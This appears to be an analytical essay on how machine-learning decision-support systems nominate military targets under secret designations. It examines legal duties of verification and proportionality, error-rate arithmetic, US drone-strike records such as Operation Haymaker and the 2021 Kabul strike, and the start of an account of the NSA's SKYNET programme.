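# Accountability for automated target nomination under secret designations

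## How a target is nominated and what the law requires

Target nomination is the step in a military operation at which a person or a piece of software proposes someone or something for attack, before anyone approves the strike. For most of the history of air warfare, staff officers and intelligence analysts did this work by hand. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now do part of it with machine learning, which is software that works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of these products are *decision-support systems*, which rank, flag or recommend while a human formally decides. They save a great deal of labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person team of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used one, the Maven Smart System, to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

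A nomination depends on an earlier official decision, the *designation*, which places a person, group or site in a category that forces may attack. Governments often classify the list, the criteria or the supporting evidence, which makes the designation secret. An outsider who wants to know whether a nomination was right then faces both state secrecy and software that even people with a clearance may find hard to understand. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on human control of military AI, cites law professor Ashley Deeks's book on this combination, *The Double Black Box*.

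### From designation to damage assessment

Suppose an air force is fighting an armed group, the Front, in a foreign country, and a man named Daran repairs mobile phones in a market town there. His customers include Front fighters, teachers and taxi drivers. He swaps SIM cards all day, drives to the border for spare parts, and has never belonged to the Front.

His case starts when the government designates members of the Front as lawful targets as a class, without mentioning him. Its staff write *designation criteria*, the rules or indicators used to decide who counts as a member. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this stage legal qualification and sees few signs so far that states intend to hand it to software. NATO operations also have a political filter. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes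 that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, defines which sets of targets may enter the process.

Machine learning is used much more in the next step, nomination. Sari calls target discovery a prime use for machine learning because it requires correlating large volumes of intelligence. Suppose the air force holds the phone records of everyone in Daran's province. Engineers give the software the records of known Front members, and it finds what those records have in common: frequent changes of handset, trips to the border, calls to other members. It then scores everyone else and flags anyone above a *threshold* for the analysts. Daran's score is very high because the traffic through his shop looks like that of a man who runs couriers.

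Nothing in that pattern makes a person a lawful target. Wolf separates *legally determinative features*, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from *proxy features*, which tend to accompany them. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are targets as members of the enemy's forces, whatever they wear. In a war between states, though, uniforms are usually so reliable that the distinction hardly matters. Where fighters wear no uniform, analysts can combine weak proxies into a stronger one. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten of ten weak features has a 90% probability of being a lawful target, and a person who shows eight has a 70% probability.

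US doctrine has set a low bar for what counts as a target at this stage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) defined a target as an entity or object that "performs a function for the adversary" and that someone is considering for action. Individuals were one of five types, alongside facilities, equipment, organisations and "virtual" targets. That wording may be out of date. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarises internal documents that Bloomberg saw, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to wider use of AI in choosing targets.

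Once Daran has been flagged, analysts compile a file establishing who he is, where he works and what he supposedly does for the Front. In NATO practice, he then goes on a Candidate Target List. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. The US manual for this work, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), divides it into basic, intermediate and advanced target development and sets a time frame for "expedited" vetting. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the manual's warning, printed in bold, that carelessness at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions".

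Sari thinks this vetting is harder to automate than discovery because a source's credibility is hard to formalise. Software still does some corroboration. Israel's Habsora system, for example, reportedly checks that a flagged phone number is at the address in the file. Such a check on Daran would come back positive because his phone is in his shop. His file would then look stronger, even though the check establishes only where he is, not whether he belongs to the Front.

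Legal review follows, which NATO calls validation. The reviewers ask whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) allow the attack. The target then goes on the Joint Target List, a restricted list or a no-strike list. How thorough this review is depends a good deal on the standing of the lawyers who do it. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had undermined legal oversight of operations by removing senior military lawyers and replacing the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

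Staff then rank the validated targets according to the commander's aims, reportedly also with the help of AI tools, and the commander approves some for attack. NATO doctrine uses "nominate" only for this later stage, when staff put validated targets forward. Under the 2018 US doctrine, "sensitive" targets, such as those where the risk to civilians was high or an attack might cause diplomatic trouble, needed approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense.

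Before firing, the crew must obtain *positive identification*, confirmation that the man in view is the man on the list. They look for Daran and find him. Wolf distinguishes *classification* (does this man belong to the Front?) from *identification* (is this man Daran?). Correctly identifying a man does not protect him if the software and the analysts misclassified him weeks earlier. Older procedures typically needed only one of the two answers because soldiers decided about a person on meeting him, but a system that works from data needs both.

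For targets that appear suddenly, forces use *dynamic targeting*, which follows the same steps in less time. According to US doctrine, these targets may not get the same level of detail.

If assessors compare the result of the strike with the file, they will find the intended building destroyed and the intended man dead, and they will record a success. Only someone who asked around the market would learn otherwise. Software is starting to be used in assessment too. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report according to which the department's civilian-protection centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. Sari finds AI-enabled tools at every stage of targeting, though no existing system automates the whole process.

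### What can be secret, and from whom

The government that is Daran's enemy can keep four things secret: the list, the criteria, the evidence about him, and the model with its threshold. Each secret keeps information from different people, and a government can disclose one and withhold the others. For example, it might publish the names of the armed groups it is fighting but classify the indicators of membership.

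Because the list is secret, Daran cannot contest his place on it, give himself up, or sleep somewhere away from his children. Secrecy also makes it difficult for judges to hear a challenge, since a claimant must normally show that the decision he complains of exists.

If the criteria are secret, a man's neighbours can swear that he repairs phones, and be believed, but still not know whether repairing phones for fighters is enough to put him on the target list. Academic lawyers and legislators without a clearance likewise cannot compare the criteria with the law, because they cannot see the criteria.

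Keeping evidence secret excludes the people who could rebut it, usually the family's lawyer, a human-rights investigator or a journalist. Any customer could give the innocent explanation for the SIM cards in a sentence, but someone would first have to know that the SIM cards were the evidence.

Secrecy about the model and its threshold also affects people inside the military. Independent statisticians and engineers cannot test the software, but the military lawyer who reviews Daran's file, with every clearance she needs, may also see a score without knowing how often scores of that size are wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, lists several kinds of opacity that can cause this: technical (the system gives no readable reasons), data-related, institutional (such as classification and companies' trade secrets)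 and procedural (such as missing documentation and lack of time). Declassification would remove only some of these. Secrecy limits researchers too. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, that for the more secret ones they had to extrapolate from what is public.

### The rules of targeting

The best-known statement of the relevant law is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it does not bind American forces as a treaty. They must instead follow customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as obligatory.

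Under the basic rule of *distinction*, a force may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The United States accepts distinction as customary law.

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is doubtful counts as a civilian, and Article 52 extends a similar presumption to places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The United States long rejected this. The 2015 text of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's commentary *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), held that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". The worry at the time was that a presumption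 would probably increase the danger to civilians and weaken respect for the law. The 2023 update reversed the position, and in its announcement the Department of Defense called the presumption a legal duty. Under the new wording, reproduced in another post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

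Neither the Protocol nor the quoted passage of the Manual gives a number. This matters for automated nomination because people can easily treat a high score as information that "indicates" a military objective. Whether they should depends on how often such scores are right.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Sari and Wolf both treat the duty as customary law, or probably customary law, and the 2023 Manual has a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, characterising the target in law, and identifying the actual person or object. In Daran's case, the air force gathers plenty of information and identifies the right man, but it misjudges the information's reliability and his legal status.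 Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage from designation to identification, since care at one stage is worthless without care at later ones. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building.

"Feasible" means practicable, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when the civilians it spares outweigh the delay, use of staff or missed targets it causes. Human Rights Watch adds a limit that Wolf does not discuss in those terms. If a force chooses a fast AI-enabled method that leaves only seconds for checking, it should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse. The two positions conflict because speed is the main reason forces buy these systems, and Wolf's test would count losing it as a military disadvantage. The treaty text does not resolve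 the conflict. The Human Rights Watch view seems sounder, at least where the enemy did nothing to create the hurry, because without that limit each faster system would by itself lower the standard of care.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States accepts this rule too. Sari points out that the test presupposes a military objective, so verification has to come first. If Daran is a civilian, no weighing can justify an attack on him, and the staff weighed his customers' lives against an advantage that did not exist. Software can estimate the expected harm, but *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on such estimates can displace the judgement about context that the rule requires.

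### How often is a flag wrong?

Counting errors requires *ground truth*, the independent facts that make a flag right or wrong. Here, the ground truth is whether each person belongs to the Front. A *false positive* is a flagged person who is not a member. The *base rate* is the share of the population searched who are members, and *precision* is the share of flagged people who are members. The figures below are invented and assume a province of 100,000 people.

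| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Lower threshold, fewer members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real members | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Base rate | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Members flagged | 900 | 500 | 90 |
| Members missed | 100 | 500 | 10 |
| Civilians flagged (false positives) | 990 | 99 | 999 |
| Precision | 48% | 83% | 8% |

With the lower threshold, the software flags 90% of members and 1% of civilians. There are 99 civilians for every member, so 1% of civilians is more people than 90% of members, and more than half of those flagged are civilians. In the right-hand column, the software flags the same percentages but the Front is a tenth of the size, so eleven of every twelve people flagged are civilians.

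A higher threshold protects civilians but misses half the members. Wolf calls this the commander's dilemma. It has no technical solution for a given model and data, so somebody has to decide how many missed fighters to accept to avoid wrongly flagging one civilian. Keeping the threshold secret also hides that decision.

Statisticians normally use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of civilians whom the system flags, which is 1% in the left-hand column. In Wolf's worked examples it means the share of flagged people who are civilians, which is one minus precision and is 52% in the same column. An official who says that a system "has a 1% error rate" could be describing either. The dispute over SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that searched phone records for couriers, is about this difference.

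The same arithmetic can include human checking. Wolf calls the share of false positives that the operator catches the *detection rate*. If reviewers catch 60% of them and throw out no real members, the 990 civilians in the left-hand column fall to 396, and precision rises from 48% to 69%. He doubts that an operator could retrace how the software combined its features, especially under time pressure. An operator could realistically either judge whether the result looks plausible or use new information that the software never had. Daran's data would look wrong to a reviewer only if the reviewer already knew that he repairs phones, so in his case the new information would have to be something like the sign over his door.

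Precision also affects what the law requires. Suppose a slower version of the model would halve the errors. If 20% of flags are false, halving them spares 100 of every 1,000 people flagged; if 1% are false, it spares five. The law might therefore require the delay for the less precise system but not for the more precise one. Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution. A force that has never measured it can only guess how many people either version would wrongly flag.

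### Wrong by the criteria, wrong by the law

Designation criteria can be broader or narrower than the law, so a nomination can be correct by one standard and mistaken by the other. The table did not account for this because it was based on the assumption that "member of the Front" is the right thing to look for.

Suppose the secret criteria cover anyone who "provides communications support" to the Front. Daran repairs its fighters' phones, so he meets them. Internal auditors who checked every file against the criteria would count him as a true positive. Yet on the usual reading of the law, a shopkeeper who serves fighters like any other customers is too remote from the fighting to be taking a direct part in it, so he keeps his protection. This error is in one way worse than a misread phone record, because it repeats for every repairer in the province and better software will only find them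 faster. Wolf places it at the stage of legal qualification, where a government can wrongly treat a whole class of civilians as targets.

A person who fits no criterion on any list can still be a lawful target. For example, a woman is a lawful target while she carries shells to the Front's mortar crews during a battle. No-strike lists can also differ from the law. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany insisted that attacking an entity on the no-strike list does not always violate the law, because the entity may be listed only for policy reasons.

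A published accuracy figure therefore means little until one knows which standard the assessors used. Because of secrecy, often nobody can check Daran's case against both standards. Insiders with the file can check whether he meets the criteria, while outsiders who know his life can check whether the law allows him to be targeted.

A strike on a civilian may be an honest and reasonable mistake rather than a violation of the law, because lawyers judge a commander's decision on the information available at the time. Whether the mistake was reasonable depends on the precautions taken, so an inquiry still has to examine the evidence and the error rate.

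### What it means to answer for an error

People who ask for accountability after a strike like this one may want an explanation, a correction or a sanction, and getting one does not mean getting the others.

Most people first think of accountability as sanction, meaning that somebody bears consequences, whether an officer who faces discipline or prosecution or a state that owes reparation. Keeping a human in the chain looks like a way to secure it. DiNapoli quotes an IBM page, according to which human-in-the-loop approaches help ensure that "an actual person is accountable" for what an AI system does. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, promised in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Such a rule identifies someone to sanction, but the officer who approved the strike on Daran may be unable to say why his score was high, and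 punishing her would not change the model.

Explanation means that someone can say why a particular person was nominated and support it with evidence. This requires records of the data, the model version, the score and threshold, the criterion the person supposedly met, and what each reviewer saw before agreeing. *Reviewability* is the stricter requirement that someone outside the chain of decision can reconstruct the nomination from those records and test it. An explanation may well lead to no punishment if everyone acted reasonably on bad information.

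Correction means finding the error, compensating the family, and taking other phone repairers off the list, retraining the model or changing the criteria. It depends on people whose job is to look for mistakes after the strike. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announced a new edition of the service's targeting doctrine that adds requirements on civilian harm. But according to the Pentagon report that The Intercept obtained, the civilian-protection centre had cut most of its staff and scrapped a database of records. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the reaction might lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

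## Drone strikes on targets chosen by people

Judging whether software nominates targets better or worse than people do requires knowing how often people get it wrong. The longest record comes from the American drone and air campaigns after September 2001. In most of them, analysts proposed the targets, officers and officials approved them, and the government classified nearly all the paperwork. Outsiders know about the results mainly from leaks, lawsuits and reporters who visited the strike sites.

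### The kill lists

In Afghanistan, the coalition worked from a Joint Prioritized Effects List of people to kill or capture. The September 2010 copy that Edward Snowden leaked had 744 names. According to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, an article based on secret military documents, planners ranked each person from one (most important) to four. Of the 44 people on the list in Kunar province, only one was priority one, more than 80% were priority three, and many belonged to local groups rather than al-Qaeda.

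The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command also kept their own, partly overlapping lists. In 2010 the Obama administration began to combine them in a database called the *disposition matrix*, whose existence the Washington Post revealed in October 2012. The database held each suspect's biography, associates and known locations, and the options for capturing, transferring or killing him. Several agencies reviewed the names every three months and passed them up to John Brennan, the President's counterterrorism adviser, and the President had to approve killings outside Pakistan. Brennan also did much to shape the criteria. The government kept the list, the criteria and the evidence secret. The law professor Robert Chesney thought the Post had made too much of the matrix, which he saw as a way of managing information rather than a change of policy.

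The approval process could be demanding. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* summarises a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. All seven decision-makers, including the President, had to agree to a strike. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved group, and no intelligence could contradict this. But the task force assembled the file that the others judged, and nobody represented the target, so the decision-makers saw an innocent explanation only if the intelligence already contained it.

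### The written rules since 2013

On 22 May 2013 President Obama signed the White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance* (2013), 18 pages of rules on how officials put people on the list and approved strikes on them. Courthouse News, a legal news service, quotes its two main tests: "near certainty that a lawful target is present" and near certainty that the strike will not injure or kill non-combatants. The second test was stricter than the legal rule of proportionality.

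Still, the first test was no more reliable than the designation it depended on. A federal judge later found the guidance too imprecise for a court to apply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018).

The guidance also applied only outside "areas of active hostilities". The American Society of International Law notes that in July 2016 the administration counted Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan as such areas. The near-certainty tests therefore did not cover the three countries where American aircraft were dropping most of their bombs.

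At first the public saw only a short fact sheet about the rules. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for the full text in 2015 and announced the release of a redacted version in August 2016, more than three years after the rules took effect.

President Trump replaced the earlier rules in 2017 with the *Principles, Standards, and Procedures*, or PSP. The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* notes that the PSP emphasized flexibility and gave agency heads the main responsibility for proposing and carrying out operations. The government released a redacted text in 2021, after Trump had left office, again because of lawsuits.

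President Biden issued his own memorandum in October 2022. Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook*, relying on press reports, described it as largely a return to the 2013 standards. The administration had partly declassified the memorandum by the following summer. *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* (Kokotakis, 2023) explains that strikes on suspected militants outside Iraq and Syria again needed the President's permission.

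The rules now in force are those of 2017. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated the PSP, according to The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which covers changes made during 2025. The report has a heading for the criteria that make a group or person lawfully targetable under Congress's 2001 authorisation for the use of force, and that make someone "formally or functionally" a member of a covered group. The entire text under it is "No change." A reader without a clearance cannot tell what has stayed the same. (The boat strikes that began in September 2025 rest on another designation, a classified list of cartels.)

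In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to attack. CBS News learned of it from anonymous officials, and Hegseth confirmed the story in a post that read "Correct." One of those officials said the change could weaken armed groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

### Signature strikes

A *signature strike* is an attack on unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. The review process for the disposition matrix allowed such strikes, for example on unknown men who seemed to be packing a vehicle with explosives.

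If the men are loading a bomb, their names hardly matter in law, because the behaviour makes them lawful targets. The difficulty comes when the behaviour is only a proxy. Khan (2021), who led a New York Times investigation of the air war against the Islamic State (ISIS), found military files in which men on five motorcycles had shown the "signature" of an imminent attack by driving quickly and in formation, though they were ordinary motorcyclists. In the autumn of 2016, an American unit near the Syrian city of Manbij watched three men with canvas bags working in an olive grove. A former Air Force intelligence officer told Khan's colleagues that the men were unarmed and nowhere near any fighting. The unit insisted they were fighters and killed them.

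Signature strikes are also harder to check afterwards. When a force attacks a named man, an investigator can ask whether it killed that man and whether his file was sound. If the man was unidentified, he has no file, so someone has to find out who he was from people who knew him.

### Operation Haymaker

From January 2012 to February 2013, American forces hunted individual militants in the mountains of north-eastern Afghanistan in a campaign called Operation Haymaker. They had informants on the ground, phone tracking and drones, so this was a fairly favourable test of nomination by people. Every mission began with one person. If the force killed or captured him, it recorded a "jackpot". It recorded people it killed as "EKIA", for "enemy killed in action". The Intercept obtained the figures for five months of 2012:

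| | Ground raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| "Success rate" | 48% | 70% |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |

The military's success rate is the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions, so a strike that killed its target and ten other people counted the same as one that killed only the target. Dividing the 19 jackpots by the 155 dead instead gives about 12%, though the leaked table does not make clear whether the 155 include the 19. Over the whole fourteen months, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots, which gives 16% by the same measure.

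These percentages do not measure the precision of the nominations. A militant commander often has his men around him, so some of the other dead were probably fighters, and a strike on a correctly nominated man can also kill bystanders. Lawful targets could make up anywhere from about an eighth to nearly all of the dead, and the leaked documents do not allow a narrower estimate.

Mistaken identity was easier to detect after raids than after airstrikes. Soldiers captured 61 people in the raids, 48 of whom were not the intended targets. Those 48 were alive and could say who they were. After an airstrike, analysts identified the dead from intercepted calls and informants, which sometimes took several days. This difference may partly explain why airstrikes appear to have found their targets more often than raids did, though targets may also have escaped from the raids.

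The request to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, was dated 30 October 2012 and marked between nine and ten on a ten-point confidence scale. Within a week, a drone crew matched a man in a white cap to signals linked to Munib and killed him. The record listed one enemy killed and the jackpot as "pending". Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. Either NATO's account was misleading or the drone had killed somebody else, and The Intercept could not establish which.

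Wrongly nominating someone as a militant can also lead him to become one. Early in the war, a business rival falsely told the Americans that Haji Matin, a timber trader, was a militant. The Americans bombed his house and killed several of his relatives, and he became a formidable insurgent leader. A decade later, Munib's file included Matin's photograph as an associate, and anyone auditing the lists in 2012 would have counted him as a correct entry.

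### How the dead became enemies

An intelligence source who had worked on such missions told The Intercept that the military recorded each dead person in the EKIA (enemy killed in action) column unless evidence proved that the person was not a man of military age or was not a fighter. The command responsible declined to answer questions because the campaign was still classified, so this account of the rule depends on one anonymous person.

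If he is right, the rule would keep the official error rate low however many civilians died. Suppose strikes kill 200 people, 100 of them civilians, and the military receives proof of innocence for one civilian in twenty. It would record five civilians and 195 enemies, an official error rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 50%. If all 200 were civilians and the same share were proven innocent, the official rate would be 5%. The official rate can never exceed the share of civilians who are proven innocent, and hardly anyone in a remote valley can provide that proof.

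The law presumes the opposite, that a person is a civilian. That presumption governs the decision to attack, so an officer could in principle respect it before a strike and still fill in the casualty record by the opposite rule. But commanders would use that record to check whether their decisions had been right. If Daran, the phone repairer in the earlier example, had been killed while standing next to a wanted man, he would have been recorded as an enemy.

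Figures from the later war against ISIS look much like what such a rule would produce. By April 2016 the Pentagon was reporting 25,000 fighters and 21 civilians killed in Iraq and Syria, fewer than one civilian per thousand deaths. Khan's colleagues also investigated a March 2019 strike on a crowd at Baghuz in Syria. When they presented their findings to the military, Central Command acknowledged about 80 deaths and said 16 of the dead were fighters and four were civilians. It said it was unclear whether the other 60 were civilians, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms.

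### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of ISIS, killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Over the following days, more than 60 intelligence reports warned of further attacks. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city, and other intelligence pointed to a particular compound as a base for ISIS-K planners. The general in charge, Kenneth McKenzie, later gave an hour-by-hour account of the day of the drone strike in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published.

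At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at the compound and someone there handed the men in it a bag. Drones followed the car for the next eight hours, and as many as six were assigned to the search that day. The driver picked up another man, went to an office, and unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time, an intercept indicated that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with what analysts judged to be explosives. The driver dropped off his passengers one by one and at 4:51 p.m. backed into a yard about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit the car, after the strike team had reported two adult men in the area and no civilians.

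Officials at first expressed little doubt about the strike. The day after it, in a briefing that CNN (2021) broadcast, Major General Hank Taylor described the car as "known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat". The military said secondary explosions showed that the car had held a substantial amount of explosives. Central Command acknowledged within hours of the strike that civilians might have died, but on 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called it a "righteous strike", according to an NPR report carried by GPB.

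In less than two weeks, reporters identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer who worked for an American charity that fights malnutrition. The office he had visited was the charity's, and the heavy objects in his boot were canisters of water for his family. Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021) reported that he had stopped at the supposed ISIS compound to collect a colleague's computer. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children. On 17 September McKenzie admitted the mistake and said the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car. He still described the compound as an ISIS-K site and said militants had fired rockets from it the day after the strike. Khan's colleagues found that the building the military called a safe house was the home of an aid worker and his family.

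The team watched the driver for eight hours, and McKenzie stressed that this "was not a rushed strike". But most of what they saw was as likely if the driver was innocent as if he was a bomber, since aid workers also carry containers, collect colleagues and make several stops in a day. No amount of such evidence should change anyone's estimate, yet each new stop seems to have made the team more certain. When asked about future strikes, McKenzie said that his forces had lacked the time to study the driver's normal pattern of life. A call to the charity might have settled the matter, but the team did not know it was a charity. They fired in self-defence under a standard of "reasonable certainty", and McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to need a higher standard.

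The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a fact sheet of about a page, gives his conclusions. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". (Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes.) JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that he also reviewed the footage and found that the team had missed a child who was visible shortly before the strike. He recommended guarding against confirmation bias, sharing information better during an operation and reviewing how teams check for civilians.

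Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reported that Said found an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people and no individual criminal negligence. He recommended no discipline and left the decision to commanders, and in December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice to take no action against anyone. Said's full report is still secret. It is the version that would matter most to an outsider, because only it sets out the intelligence that led the team to the compound and the car. The public got at least a partial explanation because the strike took place in a capital city full of journalists.

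### The casualty files

Most American strikes took place where no reporter could go at the time. Khan used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain the military's own assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. She received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments. Assessors rated a report credible if they decided that an American-led strike had "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. They rated 216 reports credible, or about one in six.

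Between 2016 and 2021 she and her colleagues visited the sites of 60 cases the military had judged credible and about three dozen it had dismissed or not yet assessed. At 35 of the 60 they found the exact point of impact and people who had survived or seen the strike, and they checked names against death certificates and hospital records. The military's assessors had visited a site in one case out of 1,311 and had interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

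The causes looked different from the ground:

| Cause of civilian casualties | In the military's credible cases | At the sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians present but not detected | About a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Someone walked into the area after the weapon was fired | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure given |
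| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |

The rows overlap because one strike could have several causes. The visited sites were not a random sample, and the reporters were probably more likely to find the worst cases because a strike that killed many people leaves more witnesses. Still, the gap in the first row is what one would expect if the military seldom learned who it had killed. The video shows someone who walks into view, but a civilian mistaken for a fighter still looks like a fighter on it, so the error comes to light only when someone asks the neighbours.

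The first row also concerns wrong nominations most directly. In January 2017 a planned strike on an ISIS "foreign fighter headquarters" in East Mosul hit three family homes and killed 16 people. Three ISIS buildings down the street were not hit. The assessors had 82 seconds of footage, saw no civilian bodies in it and rejected the report of civilian deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of enquiries from the newspaper. At the sites reporters visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned long in advance as in hurried ones, so more time alone would not have solved the problem. At a supposed explosives factory in Syria, the white bags that analysts took for ammonium nitrate most likely contained cotton.

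People involved in targeting sometimes recognized an error before the strike. In March 2016 officials met to validate a strike on a suspected chemical-weapons plant in Mosul. Video had shown ten children playing beside it, and the military classified them as "transient", meaning only passing through. A representative of the US Agency for International Development objected that parents in a war zone would not let children stray far, so the families probably lived there. Officers overruled her. The strike killed 21 people who had sat down to dinner together. The later assessment found that the attack had "fully complied" with the law of war, but recommended investigating how the target had been developed.

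Many of the dismissals were basic mistakes. Assessors dismissed more than half of the rejected reports because they found no matching strike in the military's logs, but reporters found that the logs placed some strikes more than 500 yards from where they landed, and one five miles away. Assessors closed a report of more than 30 deaths in the Mosul district of Siha because they could not find the district, which was on Google Maps as "Sihah". When a report came from journalists or organisations that had investigated on the ground, the military's death toll roughly matched what Khan found. In the other credible cases she visited, the real toll was nearly double the official one.

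The unit that carried out a strike often assessed it too. By late 2018, one Special Operations task force in Syria was describing about 80% of its strikes as self-defence, which let it bypass much of the normal vetting. Officers who reviewed the footage suspected the task force of adding details, such as a gun, to justify the strikes. The same task force called in the strike at Baghuz. An Air Force lawyer reported that strike as a possible war crime and spent two years trying to get it investigated. An Army review in 2022 again found no violation of the law of war.

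None of the 1,311 files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and survivors received fewer than a dozen condolence payments. The military's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, answered that an honest mistake based on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline, and that ISIS deliberately hid among civilians. Both are fair legal points, but they do not explain why only a quarter of the files contained any further review, recommendation or lesson.

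The files also don't give an error rate for human nomination, because they cover only strikes that drew complaints. An earlier study by Khan and a sociologist came closer by starting from the strikes themselves. They investigated 103 strikes in one part of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The one-in-five figure includes both wrong nominations and strikes that killed bystanders near a correct target.

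The military had data that could have helped it avoid mistakes. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff commissioned a study of civilian deaths, and one of its researchers, Lawrence Lewis, tried to analyse the assessments together to find out why strikes went wrong. Almost all of his findings were cut from the report. The assessment forms had no box for recording a misidentification, and in a dissenting footnote Lewis and a colleague warned that the military, with few troops on the ground, was probably undercounting them.

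## SKYNET, the NSA's search for couriers in phone records

Before software can learn from past cases to pick out targets, someone has to decide which people in those cases really were targets. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, faced this problem when it tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistani phone records. Its engineers described the attempt in *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a set of 20 slides dated 5 June 2012 that Edward Snowden later leaked. Unusually for a secret programme, the slides include measured error rates.

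The agency looked for couriers because they could lead it to the men they worked for. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, noted that the CIA had used calling patterns to track a courier to Osama bin Laden's hiding place.

### How the system worked

SKYNET used metadata, which shows which phones were in contact, when, and near which mast, but not what anyone said. *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), a second NSA presentation that The Intercept published, states that the agency was getting these records in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies. The engineers scanned about 55 million *selectors*, which are identifiers, such as phone numbers, that an analyst can search for. These were all the selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

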